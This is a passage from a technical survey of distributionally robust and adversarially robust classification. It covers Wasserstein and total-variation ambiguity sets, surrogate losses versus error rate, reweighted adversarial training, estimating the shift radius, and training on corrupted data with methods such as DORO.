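The two kinds of ball are nevertheless related. If the average move is at most r, then at most r/ε of the mass can move farther than ε. An order-1 ball with fixed labels therefore lies inside the LP ball with budgets ε and r/ε, for any choice of ε, which gives

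worst-case error over the order-1 ball ≤ R_ε(h) + r/ε

For feature 2, taking ε just under 0.1 gives a bound of 0.01 + 0.20, which equals the exact value in the table. When the distances to error vary, the bound is usually loose.

For a linear classifier, Ho-Nguyen and Wright turn the order-1 problem into a training objective:

minimize r‖w‖ + the average ramp loss

The ramp loss is 1 for a record on the wrong side of the boundary and falls to 0 as the record's score on the correct side rises from 0 to 1. The size of the weights w is their norm that matches the attacker's distance, which for ℓ∞ moves is the sum of the weights' absolute values. A weight of 10 on feature 2 gives every correctly classified record a score of 1, so the objective is 0.02 × 10 + 0.01 = 0.21, as in the table.

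Because the ramp loss is capped at 1, a mislabelled record far on the wrong side of the boundary has no more influence than one just across it. In Ho-Nguyen and Wright's tests with mislabelled records, the ramp loss was more robust than the hinge loss, which keeps growing with distance. However, the ramp loss is not convex, so training could stop at a poor solution. Standard descent methods appeared to find the best solution in their experiments, and Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that this solution is the only stationary point for spherically symmetric distributions.

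### A lower Wasserstein loss with more errors

The mismatch between surrogate losses and the error rate also affects Wasserstein balls. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, ask which losses rank classifiers by worst-case loss in the same order as by worst-case error. They require the two rankings to agree for all finite datasets, positive radii and pairs of classifiers, with labels held fixed. Only a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss, plus a constant that may depend on the label, qualifies. Cross-entropy does not, because it also falls as confidence in a correct answer rises.

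A classifier that is almost always wrong can have a lower cross-entropy than one that is always right. Suppose there are two classes, and the records are so far apart that a pointwise attacker cannot change either classifier's output on any of them. Classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 0.501 on every record, so it makes no errors, and its cross-entropy is 0.691. Classifier B gives the correct label a probability of 0.499 on 99% of the records and 0.99 on the rest. It is wrong 99% of the time, but its cross-entropy is lower, at 0.688. Le and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur under cross-entropy at every positive radius and for every order of the Wasserstein distance, with a gap in worst-case error as close to 1 as desired.

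The theorem shows that, for two given models, a lower worst-case loss is no evidence of a lower worst-case error. It does not show that adversarial training tends to produce classifiers like B. Le and colleagues compared one trained CIFAR-10 network with eight others. At all three orders tested, one of the eight had both higher accuracy under their attack and higher cross-entropy than the first.

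They also built an attack that targets the error rate directly. It searches for nearby misclassified versions of each image and then uses a linear program to decide how much mass to move to each. The table gives the lowest accuracy they found with any search method, for one network per dataset. On the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale, the radius was 8 for the CIFAR datasets and 4 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | No attack | Limit on each image (W∞) | Limit on the average squared distance (order 2) | Limit on the average distance (order 1) |
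|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

An attacker with an average budget can make small changes to images close to the boundary and use what remains on images that would be safe under a per-image limit. These accuracies are upper bounds on the true worst-case accuracy, since a better search could find closer errors. Running the sorting procedure exactly requires each image's exact distance to error, which is difficult to find for a neural network.

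### Perturbing and reweighting during training

Ordinary adversarial training uses the W∞ ball. The algorithm alters each training image by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that increase the loss and returns to the perturbation ball whenever a step leaves it. The algorithm then updates the network on the altered images, weighting them equally.

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, add a second attack, which changes the weights. To turn P into Q, the attacker first reweights the existing records, giving an intermediate distribution, and then moves the reweighted records. An information divergence such as Kullback–Leibler (KL) measures the first step, and a transport cost measures the second. Their sum, minimized over intermediate distributions, must stay within one budget. This attacker can move mass off the data only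 by transport, whereas the LP attacker can place it on an arbitrary new input for a fixed amount of the budget.

Training repeats three steps:

1. For each record, find the altered input with the highest loss after subtracting λ times the transport cost.
2. Give each record a weight that rises with this penalized loss. With the KL divergence, the weight is proportional to exp(loss/λ).
3. Update the network on the weighted losses, and adjust λ by the same descent method.

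If three altered records have losses of 0.2, 1 and 2 and λ = 1, their weights are 0.32, 0.72 and 1.96, compared with 1 each in ordinary adversarial training. Some other divergences give low-loss records no weight until their losses rise again.

Birrell and Ebrahimi added reweighting to three existing methods, TRADES, MART and UDR. TRADES and MART are forms of adversarial training that also penalize differences between the predictions on an image and its altered version. UDR replaces the hard limit ε with a soft one, so an altered image can fall just outside the perturbation ball if it is especially damaging. Each cell below gives the accuracy without reweighting, then with it. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

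| Method and dataset | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 80.8% → 80.8% | 49.1% → 51.8% |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 81.9% → 81.0% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| UDR, CIFAR-10 | 81.7% → 80.3% | 48.4% → 48.6% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-100 | 68.1% → 67.1% | 46.7% → 49.9% |
| MART, CIFAR-100 | 68.1% → 65.5% | 44.8% → 50.2% |
| UDR, CIFAR-100 | 73.5% → 70.5% | 41.9% → 43.8% |

Reweighting improved accuracy under attack in every row, by between 0.2 and 5.4 points, but usually reduced accuracy on unaltered images. It adds at most two numbers to the network's parameters, so it requires little extra computation. The comparison is not entirely controlled, because most of the figures without reweighting come from the earlier paper that introduced UDR. That paper's combination of TRADES with a soft limit is also highly competitive on CIFAR-10, with 49.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and 84.4% without an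 attack. Reweighted TRADES is 1.9 points more accurate under AutoAttack but 3.6 points less accurate without an attack.

The improvement must come from how the surrogate loss guides training, or from better performance on new data, because reweighting does not provide a better target for the 0-1 loss. Suppose the attacker may reweight the records within an f-divergence ball and then move each input by at most ε. The attacker gains only by giving more weight to records that can be misclassified after such a move, which have probability R_ε(h). By the averaging argument of Hu and colleagues, the worst-case error then depends on the classifier only through R_ε(h), and a lower R_ε(h) never gives a higher worst-case error. Reweighting would therefore be pointless with a perfect optimizer for the 0-1 loss.

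### Adding sampling error

In *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) are mainly concerned with performance on new data. Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which the error under attack keeps falling on the training data but starts to rise on test data. Bennouna and colleagues attribute the gap between training and test loss partly to the usual difference between the two samples, and partly to the network adapting to perturbations aimed at a model trained on one particular sample. They prove that this second contribution is never negative, under an assumption that holds for convex losses but not necessarily for neural networks.

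This ambiguity set has three budgets, ε, α and a KL radius. An LP ball around the training data lets the attacker perturb every input by at most ε and replace a fraction α of the records. A KL ball around each resulting distribution then allows for sampling error. For the ten records with a threshold at 0, ε = 0.5 raises the worst-case error to 0.30, adding α = 0.05 raises it to 0.35, and adding a KL radius of 0.05 raises it to about 0.51. If α and the KL radius are both zero, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

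The three budgets lead to a certificate. If fewer than a fraction α of the training records are corrupt and test-time perturbations stay strictly within ε, then with high probability the worst-case loss over the set is at least as large as the test loss under attack, simultaneously for all settings of the network's parameters. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially with the product of the number of records and the KL radius. Unlike randomized smoothing, this certificate covers only the average loss.

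The training algorithm starts each update with the same PGD search as ordinary adversarial training. It then solves a small convex problem to find the weights on the losses. If the KL radius is zero, the solution follows the TV sorting procedure described earlier, with radius α, applied to the altered images. A positive KL radius shifts more weight toward high losses. The algorithm then updates the network with a step on the weighted sum of the losses. Training this way takes less than 6% longer than ordinary adversarial training.

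In the theorem, the attacker can move the fraction α to the largest loss over all possible inputs and labels, but this algorithm uses the largest loss among the altered images in the current batch. PGD may also miss the most damaging perturbation. Both approximations can make the computed loss too low, so it is only an estimate of the certified bound. In the experiments, the computed loss exceeded the test loss when the budgets were large enough.

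Bennouna and colleagues tested robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 with ε equal to 8 pixel steps, 200 passes through the data and α = 0. The table gives the test error under a PGD attack at the end of training and at the best point during training.

| Training method | Final error | Best error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 53.9% | 46.8% |
| TRADES | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Bennouna and colleagues | 49.6% | 47.8% |
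| Ordinary, with early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |

The new method had the lowest error of those that ran to the end, but ordinary adversarial training did better when stopped early. Bennouna and colleagues argue that the best stopping point may be hard to find because the test error changes steeply around it. On this benchmark, though, early stopping came within 0.2 points of its best result.

The other two budgets address problems that early stopping was not designed for. When Bennouna and colleagues mislabelled up to 25% of the training images, a positive α lowered the test loss, and helped more as that share grew. Too large an α made the network too conservative and raised the loss again. When they used only 5% to 50% of the training data, a positive KL radius lowered the test loss and made it vary less between samples, especially for the smallest samples. They also report that the full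 method outperformed existing defences when the data had both kinds of corruption.

These results do not show which of the two training methods is better, because Birrell and Ebrahimi measured accuracy under AutoAttack, while the table above uses a 10-step PGD attack. The theoretical guarantees also differ. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) shows that the lowest worst-case loss on the training sample approaches the lowest worst-case loss on the true distribution as the sample grows. This result covers soft limits and reweighting, and assumes that the loss is bounded and does not change too abruptly with the input. The certificate of Bennouna and colleagues gives an upper bound on the test loss even when some training records are corrupt, but it does not determine how far below the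 bound that loss will be.

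## Where does the radius come from, and what can samples say about it?

To use a TV ball, a developer needs a radius δ and a centre distribution P. The results so far take both as given, but in practice the developer has only a finite sample from P.

### A sample is as far from its source as possible

Suppose n records come from a source distribution with a density. The event "the input equals one of these n records" has probability 1 under the empirical distribution and 0 under the source, so the TV distance between them is 1, however large n is. A TV ball of radius below 1 around the empirical distribution therefore never contains the source.

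If only K outcomes are possible, the distance does shrink as the number of records n grows. Its average is at most ½√((K − 1)/n), which is about 0.05 for 100 outcomes and 10,000 records. Digital images also have finitely many possible values, but even a large sample of photographs rarely contains the same one twice, so the bound is useless for them.

Wasserstein distances of finite order behave better, because a record only has to lie near the mass it represents. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) bounds the average order-1 distance by a multiple of √d · n^(−1/d), for data with bounded covariance in d ≥ 3 dimensions. Halving this bound takes 8 times as many records in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. The W∞ distance between a normal distribution and any sample from it, however, is infinite, because for any ε, some of the mass lies farther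 than ε from every record.

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) note in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* that a ball containing the source is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary. Smaller balls can also work, though the proofs usually require the family of loss functions to be simple enough.

### Estimating the worst-case error

For the 0-1 loss, the obstacle is easy to avoid. TV distance compares two distributions on every event, including events chosen after seeing the sample, but the TV-robust risk, min(1, R(h) + δ), depends on the probability of only one event, the error set E. The classifier determines E before anyone draws the test cases, so the error rate on fresh test cases estimates R(h), the only unknown.

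Suppose h makes 80 errors on 1,000 independent test cases. The estimate of R(h) is 0.080, with a standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92/1000) = 0.0086. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.063 to 0.097. Adding δ = 0.05 gives an estimate of 0.130 for the TV-robust risk, with an interval from 0.113 to 0.147.

The calculation requires test cases that were drawn from P and were not used to train or choose h. It also assumes that δ is known. If the developer knows only that δ lies between 0.02 and 0.10, the range widens to 0.083 to 0.197, and even unlimited test data would narrow it only to 0.10 to 0.18.

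### What can justify δ

Test cases from P carry no information about how far future data will depart from P, so δ has to be set using other information. The most reliable basis is a limit on an attacker's access to the data. If a platform lets each contributor supply at most 3% of the records, one hostile contributor can change the distribution by at most 0.03 in TV distance.

Without such a limit, an audit can help. Suppose inspectors compare 300 randomly chosen records with the originals and find no alterations. If 1% or more of the records were altered, a result this clean would occur less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). The developer can therefore put the altered share below 1% with 95% confidence. But the audit covers only existing data and alterations that the inspectors can recognize.

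Past shifts are a weaker guide, because the next one may be larger. For a single classifier, the developer can look at the change in error rate instead of the TV distance. An example would be an increase of 0.02, from 8% to 10%, when a hospital last changed its scanners. The same shift may have raised another classifier's error rate by more.

How a radius should change with sample size also depends on its purpose. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that a radius meant to cover sampling error should shrink as the sample grows, while one meant to cover a lasting shift should stay constant. More training data do not reduce the difference between training and deployment conditions.

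### Measuring the distance between two samples

Without further assumptions, no method can use a sample from last year and one from this year to measure the TV distance between the two distributions in high dimensions.

To see why, consider the 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 100 pixels. In one scenario, every image is equally likely in both years, so the TV distance is 0. In another, the possible images are split at random into two halves, and each year's images are drawn uniformly from a different half, so the TV distance is 1. With 10,000 images from each year, the chance of seeing any image twice is below 10⁻²¹ in both scenarios. Without a repeat, the data are 20,000 distinct random images in either scenario, so no procedure can tell a distance of 0 from a distance of 1.

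Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, note that earlier methods assumed discrete distributions or distributions from a known class. They compute a lower bound instead, using a discriminator, which is a classifier that guesses which sample an input came from. The inputs that it assigns to the new sample form an event, and the probability of an event cannot change by more than the TV distance. It follows that

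TV(P, Q) ≥ accuracy on old inputs + accuracy on new inputs − 1

If the discriminator recognizes 80% of the old inputs and 65% of the new ones, the TV distance is at least 0.45, apart from sampling error. With 1,000 inputs from each year, subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a lower bound of 0.42. Bounds computed this way are too high about 5% of the time.

Both accuracies must come from inputs the discriminator was not trained on. A discriminator that memorizes its training data can separate two samples perfectly even if they come from the same distribution. In *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025) compare real graphs with computer-generated ones. They avoid this problem by training on half of each sample and testing on the other half. They mainly estimate a different distance, the Jensen–Shannon distance, for which logistic regression gave looser bounds than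 a stronger discriminator did.

*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that, ignoring sampling error, the bound falls short of the TV distance by exactly twice the discriminator's excess error, which is its error rate minus the lowest possible error rate. The discriminator above has an average error of 27.5%. The lowest possible error is unknown, but if it were 20%, the TV distance would be 0.60 and the bound would fall short by 0.15.

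The discriminator's cutoff also affects the estimate. Michel and Näf compare a 12-dimensional normal distribution with a mixture of 99% that distribution and 1% a copy shifted by 3 in two coordinates. The TV distance between them is about 0.0097. They use a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, with 10,000 inputs from each distribution. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, its accuracies on the two distributions add up to slightly less than 1, which gives no evidence of a difference. At a cutoff of 0.7, it correctly classifies 99.87% of the inputs from the original distribution and 0.75% of those from the mixture, which gives an estimate of 0.0062. Michel and Näf also construct a bound that remains valid when the data determine the cutoff.

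A discriminator can therefore show that δ is too small, but not that it is large enough. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the distributions may be close, or it may be a poor discriminator.

### Corrupted records

Corruption of the training data is easier to express as a radius, because overwriting a fraction δ of the records changes the empirical distribution by at most δ in TV distance.

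Huber's contamination model replaces P with (1 − ε)P + εN. It is narrower because the attacker chooses the foreign distribution N but not which genuine records to displace. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a rare tumour. With 5% Huber contamination, about 47 or 48 of the training scans would still be genuine examples of it, but an attacker who can overwrite any 50 scans can remove all the examples. Li and colleagues use this stronger attacker, who sees the whole clean sample before choosing which records to replace.

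Suppose the corrupted training distribution is within TV distance ε of the clean one, and h has the lowest error rate (expected 0-1 loss) on the corrupted distribution of any classifier in a model class. Then h's error rate on clean data exceeds the lowest in the class by at most 2ε. Corruption raises the error rate of the best classifier on clean data by at most ε, h does at least as well as that classifier on the corrupted data, and h's error rate rises by at most another ε on clean data. With a surrogate loss, there may be no such limit, because a single record can have an enormous loss.

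### Guarding against hard records or discarding them

A learner who expects a shift at deployment should prepare for high-loss records to become more common. If the training data are corrupt, those records are the most suspicious, and it may be better to discard them. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the difference to timing. In DRO, the distribution changes after the learner chooses a model, so the learner minimizes the largest loss over the ball. In robust statistics, the data are contaminated before the learner chooses, so the learner can try to undo the contamination, for instance by minimizing the smallest loss over a set of plausible clean distributions.

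In the earlier example of five records with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, the average loss is 0.60. At a TV radius of 0.2, the pessimistic learner uses a worst-case average of 0.98. The optimistic learner replaces the hardest record with a second copy of the easiest, which lowers the average to 0.22. The record with loss 2.0 has a weight of 0.4 in the pessimistic calculation and 0 in the optimistic one.

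For the 0-1 loss, the two approaches lead to the same classifier because the lowest error rate over the ball, max(0, R(h) − δ), ranks classifiers in the same order as the highest, apart from ties at 0 and 1. The two approaches differ only through the surrogate loss, which determines how strongly each record influences training.

How well a learner can tell whether the hardest record is an error or a rare but genuine case depends on what it knows about the source. Chan and colleagues argue that DRO emphasizes such records because it usually assumes nothing about the source, so any outlier could be genuine. Suppose the source is known to be normal with standard deviation 1, and an attacker has changed 5% of it. Two means can both fit the corrupted distribution only if their normal distributions are within TV distance 0.10, so the means are at most 0.25 apart. If the source could have any shape,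 its mean could be anything, because the attacker might have removed 5% of the mass from arbitrarily far away.

Chan and colleagues study the ambiguity set that Bennouna and Van Parys built from a TV budget for corruption and a KL budget for sampling error. They prove that it is the smallest confidence set with a given coverage guarantee. For certain families of distributions that differ only in location, including the normal family, restricting the set to the family makes it no wider than an interval based on Huber's classic estimator and removes its tendency to emphasize high losses.

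They also criticize the optimistic approach because, in their view, minimizing the smallest loss is the opposite of a robust formulation, and earlier work defended it mainly by showing that it reproduces established methods. Blanchet and colleagues' timing argument supports the approach more directly, but it still depends on a sensible set of plausible clean distributions, since without one the learner can dismiss any inconvenient record as corrupt.

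### DORO: trim, then guard

A learner may face both corrupt training data and a later shift. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) address both in *DORO* by combining outlier removal with DRO. They assume Huber contamination and want good accuracy on every subpopulation of the clean data. In each batch, their algorithm drops the fraction ε of records with the highest loss, then takes a training step on a DRO objective for the rest. With a batch of 1,000, ε = 0.01 and CVaR over the worst 10%, it drops 10 records and trains on the 99 with the next-highest losses.

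They developed the method after finding that DRO training was unstable on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset. DRO became stable when they removed the 1,000 training records, out of 5,049, with the highest loss under ordinary training. This alone is weak evidence that outliers caused the problem, since the removed records may have included genuine hard cases. More convincingly, flipping 20% of the remaining labels hardly affected ordinary training but greatly reduced the accuracy and stability of DRO.

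The table shows accuracy on the worst-served group, with and without trimming.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

Trimming helped in all six comparisons, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap in three of them. Zhai and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy and used group labels to select the final model. They report that selecting a model without group labels is very hard, so a developer without them should expect worse results.

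The theory requires ε to be at least the true share of outliers. For a fixed CVaR fraction, if the average squared loss is at most σ², the model that minimizes the DORO objective has a CVaR on clean data within order σ√ε of the best possible. No method can improve on that rate under the same assumption. Stronger assumptions about the loss bring the rate closer to ε.

If ε is too large, trimming can remove the people the method is meant to protect. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, so trimming 1% could discard the whole group. In one experiment, worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.005 and then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that 0.005 is close to the true noise level, but the loss of genuine hard cases could also explain the decline.

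Li and colleagues criticize both the algorithm and the theory. The guarantee applies to the model that minimizes the objective, but nothing ensures that the algorithm finds that model. In their example, the task is to estimate the mean of d-dimensional normal data centred at zero, with squared distance as the loss. The attacker puts all the outliers at a distance of √d from zero along one axis, about as far out as a typical genuine record.

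With d = 10,000 and 5% outliers, the outliers are at 100 on that axis and the mean of the corrupted data is at 5. If the algorithm starts from that mean, the squared distance is 95² = 9,025 to each outlier and about 10,025 to a typical genuine record. The algorithm therefore drops genuine records, keeps every outlier, and moves to about 5.3. Its error grows with d, unlike that of good methods from robust statistics.

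Trimming by loss fails in this example, but the failure is consistent with the DORO guarantee. The squared loss is about 10,000, so σ is too, and the theorem allows an excess loss in the thousands. The actual excess is 5.3², or about 28. A guarantee based on the size of the loss can therefore be very weak.

### A Wasserstein ball that ignores outliers

Nietert and colleagues assume that an attacker first moves the data by an average distance of at most ρ and then changes a fraction ε of it arbitrarily. They measure the distance between two distributions by replacing the fraction ε of the mass that would have to move farthest, then computing the Wasserstein distance for the result. The learner minimizes the worst loss over the distributions in a ball under this distance that also satisfy a moment condition, such as bounded covariance. This rules out distributions with too much mass in their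 tails.

Suppose the covariance is at most 1 in every direction and the best model's loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. With the order-1 distance, the loss on clean data then exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times

L · (ρ + √(dε))

No method can do better in general, except by a constant factor, because there is a matching lower bound. If the loss depends on only k linear features of the data, the corruption term shrinks from √(dε) to √(kε). For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the term is 1 in general and 0.1 when k = 1.

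Sampling error adds a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/d). *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) improves this rate to n^(−1/k) for k above 2, and to n^(−1/2) otherwise. The method first filters the corrupted sample to estimate the clean distribution, then applies ordinary Wasserstein DRO around the estimate. The guarantee holds even when the Wasserstein ball does not contain the source distribution.

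### Cleaning the data and guarding against the shift separately

Li and colleagues argue that the 2023 method suits outliers in the test data better than outliers in the training data. When ρ is zero, the method's ball reduces to a TV ball around the corrupted distribution, and the worst case in that ball gives extra weight to high losses. They also show that the worst-case squared loss is infinite when the order is below 2, so the method cannot even estimate a mean.

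Both objections leave out the moment condition. Li and colleagues treat it as a computational aid, but Nietert and colleagues include it in their problem definition and say that meaningful guarantees require it. The objection about high losses is still reasonable when the learner knows little about the covariance, since a very loose condition excludes almost nothing. Li and colleagues' complaint that the error grows with dimension applies to general losses but is weaker for linear models, where k is small.

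Their own method treats the problems as separate stages. An attacker corrupts a fraction ε of the training records, and the clean distribution later shifts by at most ρ in order-1 Wasserstein distance, with labels fixed. For linear models with a suitable convex loss, such as the hinge or logistic loss, the worst case over the shift equals

average loss on clean data + ρ · ζ · ‖w‖

where ζ is the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the score, and ‖w‖ is the size of the weights in the norm that matches the transport distance. The shift therefore adds only a penalty on the weights, and the remaining task is to minimize the average loss on clean data using corrupted records.

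Training requires weighted averages of the clean inputs, and the algorithm estimates these with a filter from robust statistics. Outliers that move an average far must also increase the variance in some direction. The filter finds the direction with the largest variance, reduces the weight of the most extreme points along it, and repeats. In the example where DORO fails, the outliers are no farther from the centre than genuine records, but they greatly increase the variance along one axis, so the filter can detect them.

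If the inputs have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the final worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most order σζ‖w*‖√ε, where w* is the best weight vector and ‖w*‖ is its Euclidean length. The sample size must grow roughly in proportion to d/ε, but the error from corruption does not grow with d. Li and colleagues describe this as the first efficient algorithm with a rigorous guarantee for both problems together. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, and it bounds the surrogate loss instead of the difference in error rates.

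Each method still needs budgets from outside the data. Nietert and colleagues show that upper bounds on the budgets are enough for a valid guarantee, though the guarantee is loose if the bounds are too high. To match the guarantee available when every budget is known, the learner needs estimates, accurate to within a constant factor, of the size of the small moves and of either the corrupted fraction or the spread of the clean data.
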